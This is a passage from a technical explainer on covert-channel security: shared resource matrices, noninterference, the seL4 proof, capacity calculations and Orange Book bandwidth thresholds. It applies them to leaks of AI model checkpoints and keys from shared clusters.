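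The analyst can discard the label row because it has no M. The size row has both marks, but the analyst can discard it too, because the mandatory rules in this example cover a file's size as well as its contents. A low process cannot read the size of a Secret file, and a high process cannot change the size of an Unclassified one. The number of free blocks remains, because a high process can change it by appending to a Secret file, and a low process can detect the change by appending to a file of its own.

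The indirect R helps designers choose a remedy. If they only stopped the system from reporting that the disk is full, the low process could still check the size of its own file. It could also time its request, as He and Gligor point out, since a request may take a different amount of time when no block is available.

Kemmerer first applied the method to the design of a secure network front end, where it revealed several storage and timing channels. The fastest could carry 5,000 bits per second in the worst case, while 20 bits per second was typical. The designers then changed the system to block or slow the channels.

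The matrix avoids a major source of false alarms because it does not require security levels for the TCB's internal variables. However, analysts cannot show that a single operation is secure by itself, so they must re-examine the matrix whenever an operation is added. The matrix may also include potential channels that a flow tool would have ruled out automatically.

The result also depends heavily on which description of the system the analyst uses. Gligor took three variables of the Xenix file system and compared a matrix built from the reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. An analyst who has only a supplier's documentation is therefore likely to miss many operations.

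Opinions differ on whether the matrix can find timing channels. Kemmerer gives conditions for such channels, including a clock and a sender that can alter the receiver's response time. According to the University of Texas lecture slides *Detecting Covert Channels*, the matrix works only for storage channels. Gligor holds that it applies to timing channels in principle but gives no specific help in finding them. An analyst can add a row for a shared processor's response time, but must already know that the processor is a relevant shared resource.

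### Noninterference

Flow analysis and the matrix both look for routes that information could take. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer instead defined noninterference by what a process can observe. Gligor explains the idea by treating the TCB as a machine that takes processes' requests as inputs and returns replies as outputs. A high process does not interfere with a low process if deleting all the high process's past inputs would not change the low process's outputs.

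To put this in symbols, let X be the high process and Y the low process. Let w be a sequence of inputs that ends with one from Y, and let Y(w) be the output that Y receives for that last input. The expression w/X stands for the same sequence with every input from X deleted. X is noninterfering with Y if, for every possible sequence w that ends with an input from Y,

Y(w) = Y(w/X).

Suppose a disk has one free block. In the sequence w, X takes the block and then Y asks for one, so Y(w) is "refused". Deleting X's input leaves only Y's request, so Y(w/X) is "granted". The outputs differ, so X interferes with Y. One such sequence is enough to show that the system lacks the noninterference property.

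The definition covers the whole history of inputs because a signal from X might reach Y only after a delay. Nobody can check every possible history, so Goguen and Meseguer proved an "unwinding theorem" in 1984 that lets analysts check single steps instead. Two states are equivalent for Y if Y cannot tell them apart by any present or later output. X is noninterfering with Y exactly when every input from X takes each state to one that is equivalent to it for Y.

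In practice, analysts give each state variable a security level and treat two states as equivalent for Y if they agree on every variable at or below Y's level. They then have to prove three properties:

- Y's outputs depend only on variables that are visible to Y.
- Inputs from a higher process never change those variables.
- Any input takes equivalent states to equivalent states, so hidden variables never affect visible ones.

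The number of free blocks breaks one of these properties whatever its level. If it is Unclassified, a Secret process changes a variable that Y can see. If it is Secret, Y's output depends on a variable that should be hidden from Y. A designer could solve this by giving each security level its own area of the disk, with its own count of free blocks.

Analysts apply the method to a formal specification or source code and end with either a proof or a step they cannot prove. Gligor wrote that it avoids false illegal flows but called it "optimistic" because its aim is to prove that no interference exists. He thought it suited isolated trusted processes better than kernels, which contain many shared variables. When he wrote in 1993, no automated tools could apply it to systems of significant size.

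### Telling real channels from potential ones

Tools that examine a specification or source code produce a list of potential channels. A potential channel is real only if two processes can use it to pass information on the running system.

Some entries on the list are harmless because the operation changes the variable in a way the sender can't use. Secure Xenix, for example, keeps a table of open files, and a high process can signal by filling it. Creating or opening a file takes up an entry in the table. The analysis also lists the "fork" operation, which starts a new process, because it alters the table. But fork only raises the number of processes that share an existing entry, so it can't fill the table.

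Other flows depend on conditions that never occur. For example, UNIX reads and writes files through the same internal function, which has separate branches for each operation. An analysis of that function finds flows in all the branches, but a process that reads a file can never trigger the flows in the write branches.

The effect of an operation also depends on the state of the system. Creating a file uses up an inode, the record that UNIX keeps for each file, only if the file does not yet exist. If it does exist, the same operation empties it and frees its disk blocks. A sender that signals through the number of free inodes must therefore first make sure that the file does not exist.

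He and Gligor explain that no program can separate real channels from potential ones in every case, because the task is equivalent to the halting problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. People have to do it instead, by writing a scenario for each potential channel that sets out how the sender signals a 0 and a 1, how the receiver reads them, and how the two restore the starting state. Kemmerer writes that this takes imagination and insight into the system. Gligor does not consider it very laborious, because there are usually far fewer potential channels than flows.

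The most convincing test is to write the sending and receiving programs and see whether a known message gets through. A first-person account on the Multicians website describes such a demonstration on Multics. When someone typed "trojan horse" into one process, the other typed out the same words a little later, with an occasional X among the letters.

A successful test proves that a channel is real, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that there is none, because an attacker may know a better scenario or wait for a quieter machine. For example, the cache attack on Google's cloud described earlier looked impractical with standard methods until researchers found a much faster way to prepare it.

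### Timing channels that source code can and cannot reveal

He and Gligor adapted flow analysis to timing channels. They search the TCB's source code for a shared variable that one operation can change and another uses to choose a branch or repeat a loop. The choice affects how long the second operation takes, so a receiver with a clock may be able to work out the variable's value. They cautiously assume that any two branches take different amounts of time, which produces some false alarms.

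Analysts also look for operations whose running time depends on a value the caller supplies. A sender can use such an operation to make its own turn longer or shorter, which changes when the next process starts. The sender and receiver need no shared variable, and any process with a clock can be the receiver, so analysts only have to list the operations a sender could use.

Some differences in timing do not appear in the code. A statement that copies one variable to another may be fast if the data is already in main memory and slow if it has to come from disk. Whether a high process can use this difference to signal depends on the machine's memory and how the system manages it. He and Gligor conclude that source code is enough to find every potential storage channel, but not every potential timing channel.

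They expected hardware-dependent channels to be difficult to use in general, but acknowledged that such channels usually have higher bandwidth. The rates researchers have since measured on GPUs suggest that this difficulty gives little protection.

### The information-flow proof of seL4

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, showed that noninterference could work for a real kernel by proving a form of it for the 8,830 lines of C code that implement the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel provides only a minimal set of services, such as memory management and messages between programs. A computer checked the proof, and Murray and colleagues believe it was the first such proof for the code of a general-purpose microkernel.

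Murray and colleagues built on an earlier proof that the C code behaves only in ways that a simpler, abstract specification allows. That work had taken about 25 person-years. They proved the information-flow property for the specification, then used the earlier proof to extend it to the code. They estimate that this saved about 90% of the effort.

The proof applies to a system divided into partitions, with a policy that defines which partitions may send information to which others. The policy can allow A to send to B and B to send to C without allowing A to send to C directly. Murray and colleagues assume that all the software in the partitions is malicious and working together, and that the attacker knows all the code. Even so, under the proof's assumptions, no sequence of instructions or kernel calls can pass information through the kernel's storage channels in violation of the policy.

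This result required adding a scheduler that gives each partition turns of a fixed length in a fixed order. Otherwise, one partition could signal to another by affecting which of them ran next. The proof found no leak that required correcting the existing code, but it identified features that partitions must not use with each other. One is synchronous messaging, in which the sender waits until the receiver is ready. The wait passes information back to the sender, even if the policy allows information to flow only from sender to receiver.

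The proof depends on several conditions:

- The system has one processor, and its hardware works correctly.
- The compiler, the start-up code and the small part of the kernel written in assembly language are correct.
- Devices do not use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write memory without going through the processor.
- The kernel does not deliver interrupts from devices to the partitions, so programs have to keep checking whether a device needs attention.

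The proof does not cover timing channels because its hardware model leaves out fine-grained timing. Murray and colleagues describe one such channel in the kernel. A partition can make a kernel call just before its turn ends, which delays the next partition's turn until the kernel is ready to switch. They argue that no one can fully rule out timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the realistic aim is to reduce their bandwidth.

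Later work removed some of the assumptions. An overview by Klein, Andronick and colleagues includes a proof that the kernel's binary code, which the processor runs, correctly implements the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler on machines where the proof applies. The overview also includes an upper limit on how long the kernel's operations can take. A system could use such a limit to refuse kernel calls near the end of a turn, which Murray and colleagues had suggested as a way to close the channel from late calls. seL4's developers have also worked on time protection, a set of mechanisms against timing channels.

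seL4's confidentiality proof still assumes a hardware model that includes every relevant information channel. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by the seL4 developers, acknowledges that their model falls short of this and that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute". The proof remains valid for the channels in the model, and a security team can use the stated assumption to identify which parts of the system it still has to examine by other means.

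### What a search can miss on an AI cluster

Each of these methods works from a description of the system, so it cannot find a channel that depends on something the description leaves out. Kemmerer claims only that the matrix increases confidence that analysts have found every channel. The problem is worst with hardware whose maker has not published the full design. The fastest GPU channel described earlier uses a unit inside a GPU core that serves memory requests one at a time, and a matrix built from an operating system's source code would probably have no row for that unit.

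A simpler rule, from the Multics account, is that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". A security team could follow it by assuming that every shared component carries a channel, without first working out how an attacker would use it. But the team would still need a complete list of what the processes share, and a manufacturer may be the only one able to provide it.

An AI cluster also violates the assumptions behind the strongest results. Kemmerer's method assumes that only one process is active at a time, but a cluster may run thousands at once. The 2013 seL4 proof assumes a single processor and no DMA. GPUs and fast network cards rely on DMA to move data, so the proof would not automatically cover a cluster that used seL4.

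Analysts can still use a matrix to study the software. For a job scheduler, the rows might include the queue length and the number of free GPUs, and the columns might include submitting, cancelling and listing jobs. For shared storage, the rows might include free space, quotas and file locks. If the developer has the source code, flow analysis can check that the matrix covers all of the software's storage channels. If a cloud provider runs the service and supplies only manuals, the Xenix comparison suggests that the matrix will miss many operations.

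For the GPUs and the links between them, analysts depend much more on experiments, and each result applies to a particular configuration. Adding a GPU model could introduce channels that earlier tests could not have found. Software updates matter too, because a change to the TCB's specification can, as Gligor notes, remove existing channels or create new ones. Analysts therefore have to repeat at least part of the search whenever the cluster changes.

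The GPU experiments described earlier examined particular components. None attempted a covert channel analysis of a whole AI cluster, which would also have to list every channel through the scheduler and shared storage. Their results prove that certain channels exist but give no indication of how many others there are.

The fastest channel that analysts have found on a cluster sets only a minimum for how fast an attacker could leak data, and an undiscovered channel might be thousands of times faster. A developer therefore cannot show that a checkpoint is too large to leak by adding up the rates of known channels. The developer would need a limit that also applies to unknown channels, such as a cap on all data leaving the cluster, or separate hardware for Secret jobs.

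## Measuring how fast a channel can leak

After finding a channel, analysts must estimate how fast it could carry data, because US guidance treats a channel largely according to that rate. According to Shieh's *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (1999), the guidance usually accepts rates below 1 bit per second and rejects rates above 100.

A measured rate, such as the 44 Mb/s on the H100, is only what one program achieved, and a better program might be faster. The usual measure is therefore capacity, the highest rate at which any program could send data through the channel with as few errors as desired. Claude Shannon developed the theory in the 1940s for ordinary communication lines.

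### Capacity without noise

Shannon defined capacity by counting messages. A sender who chooses one of eight messages conveys three bits, because log2 8 = 3. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t seconds to send. The capacity C, in bits per second, is the value that (log2 N(t)) / t approaches as t grows.

Suppose that sending a 0 takes t0 seconds, sending a 1 takes t1 seconds, and the low process always reads the bit correctly. Every message starts with a 0 or a 1. If it starts with a 0, the rest of the message has t − t0 seconds left, so there are N(t − t0) such messages. In the same way, N(t − t1) messages start with a 1. This gives

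N(t) = N(t − t0) + N(t − t1).

For long messages, N(t) grows by a constant factor x every second, so it has the form A·x^t. Substituting this and dividing both sides by A·x^t leaves x^(−t0) + x^(−t1) = 1. Since C = log2 x, x equals 2^C, and the equation becomes

2^(−C·t0) + 2^(−C·t1) = 1.

If both bits take 20 milliseconds, then 2 × 2^(−0.02C) = 1, so 0.02C = 1 and the capacity is 50 bits per second, the same as the earlier estimate for the full disk.

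If a 0 takes 10 milliseconds and a 1 takes 20, the equation becomes y + y² = 1, where y = 2^(−0.01C). This gives y ≈ 0.618 and a capacity of about 69 bits per second. A sender who used 0s and 1s equally often would average 15 milliseconds per bit, or about 67 bits per second. To reach 69, the sender has to encode the secret so that about 62% of the symbols are 0s, since those are quicker to send.

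Careful coding raises the rate more when the two times are further apart. In the earlier example of a shared processor, the high process ran for 20 milliseconds to send a 0 and 80 to send a 1. With equal numbers of each, it sent almost 20 bits per second. The capacity with those times is about 23 bits per second, which the sender reaches by making 72% of the symbols 0s.

### Millen's finite-state method

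On a real system, the time a bit takes often depends on the bit before it. Gligor's guide describes a channel on Secure Xenix that uses the table of inodes, or file records. The high process fills the table to send a 1 and leaves room to send a 0. The low process reads the bit by trying to open a file. The times below include two switches between the processes, at 3 milliseconds each.

| Table before | Bit sent | Table after | Time |
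|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | Full | 18 ms |
| Full | 0 | Has room | 18.4 ms |
| Has room | 0 | Has room | 18.2 ms |
| Has room | 1 | Full | 30 ms |

Sending a 1 takes longest when the table has room, because the high process must first open a file to fill it. If the table is already full, the high process does nothing.

Millen's method, which he published in 1989, uses one counting equation for each state. Let F(t) be the number of messages of t milliseconds that start with the table full, and R(t) the number that start with room in it. Then

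F(t) = F(t − 18) + R(t − 18.4)

R(t) = R(t − 18.2) + F(t − 30).

As before, both numbers grow by the same factor x, now per millisecond. Substituting A·x^t for F(t) and B·x^t for R(t), and eliminating A and B, gives

(1 − x^(−18)) (1 − x^(−18.2)) = x^(−48.4).

The largest solution is x ≈ 1.0336, so the capacity is log2 x ≈ 0.0476 bits per millisecond, or 47.6 bits per second.

The method assumes a noiseless channel, no other programs on the machine and no time lost to synchronisation. Gligor considers these assumptions reasonable for finding a maximum, and says that two states are enough for most covert channels of practical interest. Asarin and Dima believe that Millen was the first to treat covert channels this way. *On the Computation of Covert Channel Capacity* (Asarin and Dima, 2010) models channels that may be nondeterministic and gives methods for finding upper and lower limits on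 capacity when it can't be computed exactly.

### The informal formula

Gligor's guide also gives a simpler formula, which C.-R. Tsai and Gligor had published in 1988:

B(0) = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs).

- B(0) is the maximum bandwidth of a noiseless channel when no other programs delay the sender and receiver.
- b is the encoding factor, which is 1 in most practical cases.
- Ts is the average time the sender takes to set the shared variable.
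- Tr is the average time the receiver takes to read the variable and prepare for the next bit.
- Tcs is the time the system takes to switch the processor from one process to another. It appears twice because control has to pass to the receiver and back.

Analysts average the times over the four possible transitions between bits (0 to 0, 0 to 1, 1 to 0 and 1 to 1). For the inode table, Ts is 3.05 milliseconds, Tr is 12.1 milliseconds and the two switches together take 6 milliseconds. The total is 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or 47.3 bits per second, almost the same as the result from Millen's method.

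The results differ more for the upgraded directory channel described earlier. On the machine in the guide, removing the directory takes 180 milliseconds when it succeeds and 3,020 when it fails. The informal formula gives 0.57 bits per second. For Millen's method, the guide's own solution, x = 1.00051598, corresponds to 0.744 bits per second, 30% higher than the informal estimate. The guide prints 0.512 instead, which must be an error, because Millen's method gives the maximum rate, and that cannot be lower than the rate of a simple code.

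The informal formula gives a lower bandwidth estimate because it assumes that 0s and 1s take equally long to send and occur equally often. Millen's method accounts for an attacker who sends the quicker symbols more often. According to Gligor, the two methods' estimates differed by at most 20% on Secure Xenix when the times to send a 0 and a 1 were close.

The difference matters most after a developer has slowed a channel by delaying only its error messages. Suppose each bit takes 20 milliseconds, a refused request signals a 1, and the developer adds a one-second delay to each refusal. With equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the average time per bit rises to 520 milliseconds, so the informal formula gives 1.9 bits per second. The capacity is 4.1 bits per second, because an attacker can use a code in which only about one symbol in 18 is a 1. The informal formula therefore underestimates the remaining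 leak by more than half.

Gligor prefers Millen's method for this reason, and because it requires the analyst to set out a realistic scenario for using the channel before calculating anything.

### Noise

The simplest model of noise is the binary symmetric channel, in which each bit has the same probability p of arriving with the wrong value. Its capacity per use is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p).

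H(p) measures how uncertain the receiver still is about a bit after reading it, assuming 0s and 1s are equally common. If each bit has a 10% chance of being flipped (p = 0.1), H(p) is 0.469 and the capacity is 1 − H(p), or 0.531 bits per use. A channel that takes 20 milliseconds per bit then has a capacity of about 27 bits per second, compared with 50 if there were no errors.

An error rate of 10% therefore removes almost half the capacity. The loss is this large because the wrong bits aren't marked, so the sender has to add enough redundancy for the receiver to locate and correct them. At p = 0.5, the received bits carry no information about the sent bits, so the capacity is zero.

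The formula also makes it easier to compare experiments with different error rates. The channel between partitions of NVIDIA's GH200 ran at 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or at 15,500 with about 5%. If the errors were random and affected 0s and 1s equally, the capacities would be about 7,500 and 11,100 bits per second. The faster setting would then give the attacker about 47% more capacity, although its raw rate is 82% higher.

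The amount of noise depends on what other users do. Millen illustrates this with a machine that has one bit of state. Any input from any user flips the bit, and the low user can read it. If the low user knows whether the remaining users have made an odd or even number of inputs, the high user can send one bit per reading. If odd and even are equally likely and the low user cannot tell which occurred, the channel's capacity is zero.

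The machine fails the noninterference test in both cases, since the high user's inputs can change what the low user sees. Millen proved that noninterference implies zero capacity, provided the high user's inputs are independent of everyone else's, but his example shows that zero capacity does not imply noninterference. He calls noninterference pessimistic because it implicitly assumes that the attacker may know or control all the other inputs. This pessimism is probably sensible on a shared cluster, where an attacker who can submit jobs may be able to choose a quiet time or create the other activity.

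Noise can also affect only one of the two symbols. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a database in which users at higher levels hold copies of low data and must all approve any update to it. The high process votes against an update to send a 1 and approves it to send a 0. A 1 always arrives correctly, because one vote against is enough to block the update. A 0 arrives as a 1 if any other user votes against the update.

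With 13 other users who each vote against an update 5% of the time, about 49% of 0s arrive as 1s. The capacity is still about a third of a bit per attempt, because an update that goes through always means a 0 was sent. If 49% of 0s and 49% of 1s arrived wrong, the capacity would be almost nothing. An average error rate can therefore make a usable channel look unusable.

The general formula covers channels that have noise and whose symbols take different times to send. It divides the average information per use by the average time per use, and takes the highest value over all the proportions in which the sender might use the symbols. This calculation is often difficult even for small examples. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996) did it in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* for channels like the database one in which the two symbols also take different times.

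### What changes an estimate on a real system

Gligor reports that other programs can reduce a channel's bandwidth by up to about 75%. But the reduction depends on the system and how busy it is, so he tells analysts to ignore it and to assume that only the sender and receiver are running. He also tells them to treat synchronisation time as negligible, because the attacker chooses the method and nobody can predict it. Shieh measured lower rates than he had estimated, and attributed the difference to noise and the load from other users.

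The choice of system call can affect a channel's measured bandwidth more than the load does. About ten to forty operations can alter or reveal a typical UNIX channel variable, and analysts have to find the fastest pair that works together. For Trusted XENIX (formerly Secure Xenix), Shieh lists 0.4 milliseconds for extending a file with the "chsize" call and 420 milliseconds for shrinking one. Only shrinking a file frees disk blocks, so an analyst who used the time for extending a file would make that step of a disk-space channel appear about a thousand times too fast. Overestimating the bandwidth can lead to unnecessary delays for legitimate programs, while underestimating it leaves a leak that the developer has not allowed for.

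When calculating a channel's rate, analysts also have to include the time it takes to set up each bit and switch between processes. Switching times vary, so Gligor suggests repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times and using the smallest value. Sometimes a test program cannot send anything because using up the shared resource slows the whole machine too much. In that case, Shieh times a single refused request to get an upper limit on the rate.

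The results apply only to the configuration tested. They depend on processor, disk and memory speeds, caches, and how the system starts up. Gligor singles out memory size as the least obvious factor. A machine with less memory spends more time moving data to and from disk, so the same operations appear slower. An upgrade can also change the results substantially. The GPU channel's rate, for example, more than doubled from the V100 to the H100.

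### Using several channels at once

The Orange Book does not require analysts to consider channels used together, although Gligor recommends that they do. Suppose setting and reading a variable takes 1 millisecond and the two process switches take 6 milliseconds in total. With one variable, the channel carries a bit every 7 milliseconds, or 143 bits per second. If the sender sets eight variables before each switch, the channel carries 8 bits every 14 milliseconds, or 571 bits per second. As the number of variables grows, switching takes up a smaller share of the time and the rate approaches 1,000 bits per second. Gligor therefore suggests setting the switching time to zero as a quick approximation.

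He also suggests adding up the bandwidths of channels that run simultaneously. The H100 result is an extreme case, since every core carried its own channel.

Adding the bandwidths can overstate the total if one channel's result hides another's. Shieh describes a UNIX call for creating files that checks three shared variables in order and stops at the first error. The caller sees success or one of three errors, and these four outcomes convey two bits per call, not three. In general, a call that checks N variables this way has N + 1 outcomes. If every outcome takes the same time T, the capacity is log2(N + 1) / T.

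The combined rate of noisy channels can exceed the sum of their separate rates, although Shieh writes that it cannot. Suppose that another program randomly flips two shared bits together, and the sender can flip only one of them. The receiver learns nothing from either bit alone, but can compare the two to see exactly what the sender did. Together the two channels carry one bit per use without error, but each has zero capacity on its own, so a team that dismissed them separately would miss the leak.

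A variable with more than two values can also carry several bits at a time. On UNIX systems that number new processes consecutively, the sender can send five bits by starting between 0 and 31 processes, and the receiver can work out the count from the numbers assigned to its own processes. If starting a process takes 1 millisecond and the rest of the round takes 50, Shieh's formulas give about 20 bits per second for one bit per round and 62 for five. His five-bit calculation allows enough time in every round to start 31 processes. Extending Shannon's equation to all possible counts gives a capacity of about 83 bits per second, more than four times the one-bit rate.

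### Why capacity can mislead about short messages

Capacity describes a long transmission and can be a poor guide to a short one. Moskowitz and Kang demonstrate this with a noiseless channel that slows down each time the sender uses it. The first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 units, so the average rate, n / (2^n − 1), falls towards zero as n grows. The capacity is therefore zero, but the channel still delivers four bits in 15 units without error.

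This channel is a threat only to very short secrets. With a tick of one millisecond, leaking 20 bits takes about 17 minutes and leaking 40 bits takes about 35 years. Moskowitz and Kang's other, more worrying example is a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, yet an attacker who wants only those 100 bits gets them immediately.

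They therefore proposed a small message criterion, which sets out how much leakage of a short message a system may allow. It depends on three quantities:

- n, the length of the message in bits
- τ, the time in which the message leaks
- ρ, the fidelity, or the accuracy with which it arrives, as a percentage

For example, an AI developer could decide that no channel may deliver 256 bits within an hour at 99% fidelity. Moskowitz and Kang would tighten the limits for more sensitive data, and they insist that the criterion should supplement capacity rather than replace it.

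The criterion is more a framework than a finished test, because Moskowitz and Kang recommend no values and don't specify whether fidelity means the share of correct bits or the chance that the whole message arrives intact. The difference matters because a description of a training method may be readable with many wrong letters, but a key doesn't work until the attacker corrects every wrong bit.

Capacity can also make a short leak appear faster than it is. In the earlier example with 20 milliseconds per bit and 10% errors, dividing 256 bits by the capacity gives about 10 seconds, but reliable transmission near capacity requires long codes. If the sender instead repeats each bit 15 times and the receiver takes the majority value, the leak takes 77 seconds and all 256 bits arrive correctly about 99% of the time. Better codes would be faster, but even this crude one leaks the bits in far less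 than the developer's one-hour limit.

### The case for keeping capacity

Moskowitz and Kang accept that capacity is suitable for very long files sent over a long period. Analysts can also calculate it from the channel alone, whereas to apply the small message criterion they must first decide which secrets matter, how quickly a leak would do harm and how accurate it would have to be.

Gligor's guide, which appeared a year before their paper, had already dealt with part of the problem in discussing "transient" channels, which carry a fixed amount of data and then cease to exist. Gligor notes that capacity normally applies only to channels that can run indefinitely, but he tells analysts to consider any transient channel that could leak a large volume of data. An analyst following this advice would catch a brief channel that carried much of a checkpoint. The advice does not help with the 100-bit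 example, where the danger comes from the value of the data rather than its volume.

Researchers have continued to use capacity. Shieh's 1999 methods are all meant to find a maximum sustained rate, and *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) defines a capacity for systems in which both the sender and the receiver may have to make choices. Neither refutes the objection about short messages, because both concern how much a channel can carry.

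*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* addresses the objection by dividing systems according to the kind of leak that would compromise them. A small, fixed amount of information is enough to compromise a "fixed-source" system, whereas a "continuous-source" system is compromised only if the channel can sustain a high enough rate. On this basis, the survey challenges Shannon capacity as the standard measure and proposes another, called steganographic capacity.

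Although a one-terabyte checkpoint is a fixed amount of data, it is so large that only a sustained leak could carry it out, so capacity is the right measure for the checkpoint itself. If the same cluster holds the key that encrypts the checkpoint, the owner also needs a small message criterion, because a channel too slow or too brief to leak the weights could still leak the key.

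## Rate thresholds from the Orange Book to current standards

The Department of Defense advised on whether to tolerate a channel, given its estimated rate, in a short section of the Orange Book called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The section's figures match the limits of 1 and 100 bits per second that Shieh summarised in 1999.

### The three rates

The guideline is written for multilevel systems, which hold data at several levels of sensitivity. It contains three thresholds:

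- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's bandwidth counts as "high", and a multilevel system should not contain such channels.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most environments.
- Above one bit in ten seconds, or 0.1 bits per second, the TCB should be able to audit the use of the channel wherever possible, which means recording it for administrators to review.

A channel of 0.5 bits per second is therefore acceptable in most environments, but the system should still be able to record its use. A channel of 20 bits per second falls between the rates considered acceptable by default and those considered high. The Department of Defense conceded that removing every channel of 1 bit per second or more might be impractical on some systems. It recommended auditing the channels that remained so that administrators could detect significant leaks and deal with them through procedures.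 Several of the operating-system channels described earlier fall in this range, including the inode table at about 48 bits per second and the full disk at 50.

The thresholds look less strict as yearly totals. A channel that runs continuously at 1 bit per second carries about 31.5 million bits, or about 4 megabytes, in a year.

| Rate (bits per second) | Meaning in the guideline | Total per day | Total per year |
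|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ability to audit wanted above this rate | 1.1 kilobytes | 0.39 megabytes |
| 1 | Acceptable in most environments below this rate | 10.8 kilobytes | 3.9 megabytes |
| 100 | High above this rate | 1.1 megabytes | 394 megabytes |

A channel just inside the acceptable range could leak about four megabytes of plain text in a year, or roughly eight novels. An AI developer's written account of its training methods would probably fit within that. In the same time, a channel at the "high" threshold would carry only 0.04% of a one-terabyte checkpoint. These totals are maximums, since reaching them would require the attacker to keep the sending and receiving programs running all year.

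In Gligor's stricter version of the guideline, developers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second wherever possible and reduce the remaining ones to 1 bit per second or less. They should audit any channel above 0.1 and may ignore slower ones. The original guideline calls only for the ability to audit channels above 0.1 and does not recommend eliminating channels at that rate. A security team that claims to follow "the Orange Book limit" should therefore specify which rate it means and what it does when a channel exceeds it.

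### What classes B2, B3 and A1 required

The three rates appear in Part II of the Orange Book, which contains explanations and guidelines. The binding criteria are in Part I, which sorts systems into divisions from D (minimal protection) up to A (verified protection). Divisions B and C are split into classes. A system in class B1 has to enforce mandatory labels, but developers have to look for covert channels only from class B2 upward.

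| Class | Channels the developer must search for | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | Storage channels | Measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each channel found |
| B3 | Storage and timing channels | As for B2 |
| A1 | Storage and timing channels | As for B2, and also use formal methods in the analysis and justify any channel that remains |

The formal methods at A1 can include the flow analysis and noninterference proofs described earlier. Developers may still use informal techniques to identify timing channels.

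All three classes also require the developer to document the results of the analysis, the trade-offs involved in restricting the channels, and tests of any measures that slow them down. The system must be able to audit events that someone could use to exploit a storage channel. If auditing cannot detect the use of a known storage channel, the developer must state the channel's bandwidth.

From B3 upwards, the system must also monitor for an accumulation of events that may indicate an imminent violation of the security policy. It must alert the security administrator when the events pass a threshold and, if they continue, take the least disruptive action that will stop them. This threshold applies to recorded events in general and has no fixed connection to the three rates.

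None of these requirements sets a maximum bandwidth. Read literally, they would allow a B2 system to contain a storage channel of 5,000 bits per second if the developer had found it, measured it, documented the trade-offs and made its use auditable. The B2 requirement refers to the guideline, so an evaluator could have objected to such a channel. But Gligor points out that only the Orange Book determines compliance, and he leaves the choice of bandwidth limits to the officials who approve a particular system for use.

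The Department of Defense kept that approval separate from product evaluation. Evaluators gave a product its class without considering where buyers would use it, and the approving officials then decided whether it was secure enough for a specific site. A B3 rating therefore meant that the developer had searched for covert channels and estimated their rates, but it did not guarantee that the channels were slow.

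The auditing rules are also weaker than they first appear. Gligor notes that a system must be able to audit covert channels, but that nobody has to turn auditing on. The requirement covers storage channels of any bandwidth but not timing channels, even at B3 and A1. The guideline covers both kinds, but only above 0.1 bits per second and only "wherever possible". An attacker on a cluster that met every A1 auditing requirement might still use a timing channel between two GPU programs without leaving any record.

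### Why 100 bits per second

The Department of Defense chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It did not think a system should be called secure if it could leak information as fast as a commonly used device normally produced output.

At eight bits per character, 100 bits per second is 12.5 characters per second, or about 150 words per minute. An attacker with such a channel could receive a Secret report about as quickly as a cleared employee could display it on a slow terminal. For documents that people read at terminals, 100 bits per second was a reasonable threshold for saying that the labels had largely failed.

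The comparison is now a poor guide because the speed of common devices has little to do with the harm a leak causes. An ordinary office network connection can now carry a billion bits per second, so the same reasoning would raise the threshold by a factor of ten million, although a stolen password is no less useful to an attacker than it was in 1985.

Faster hardware has also made it harder to stay under the Orange Book's "high" threshold of 100 bits per second. Researchers measured a 44 Mb/s channel on the H100, which is 440,000 times that rate. Slowing it to the threshold would probably require that high- and low-labeled processes never share GPU cores. Even the channel between separate GPU partitions ran at 85 times the threshold.

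The lower two figures, 1 and 0.1 bits per second, were not based on such a comparison. The Department of Defense considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable because of the potential cost of reducing them, and gave no separate reason for setting the auditing level at 0.1. Gligor concludes that the two figures "are not justified based on any specific policy".

### The size and value of the secret

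How much harm a given leak rate does depends on the data. In the first of Gligor's two examples, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each with 512 × 512 eight-bit pixels. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second leaks an image in about 200 seconds, or 18 images per hour. After an hour, the attacker has less than 0.2% of the images, and an audit would very likely detect a channel that ran that long. Gligor considers this threat negligible and would tolerate 10,000 bits per second or more.

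In the second example, the system generates 64-bit encryption keys that each last one eight-hour login session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in less than 11 minutes, which leaves the attacker most of the session to use it. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key takes more than eight hours to leak.

The two limits differ by a factor of five million, so no single threshold could suit both systems. A limit of 1 bit per second would force the owner of the crop images to slow down a channel that hardly matters, and would let an attacker steal a session key in about a minute.

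Both of Gligor's limits rest on assumptions that an attacker might get around. The first assumes that the images are about equally valuable. If one image showed something important, the attacker would need only that image and could get it in three and a half minutes. Gligor does recognise that some information about the images, such as their source, may be more sensitive and need separate processing.

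The limit for keys is safe only if the attacker needs all 64 bits. At 0.002 bits per second, 32 bits leak in about four and a half hours. A modern computer can then quickly try the roughly four billion values of the other 32 bits, if the attacker has some encrypted data to test them on. A safe limit therefore has to be well below the key's length divided by its lifetime.

The harm also depends on who could receive the data. Gligor would accept channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second in a B2 system that handles only Secret and Top Secret data and cannot leak below the Secret level, because every possible recipient has at least a Secret clearance. He thinks the same rate might be unacceptable in an A1 system with a wider range of levels. An AI developer could similarly distinguish leaks to other cleared staff from leaks to a program with internet access.

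### Ease of use and combined channels

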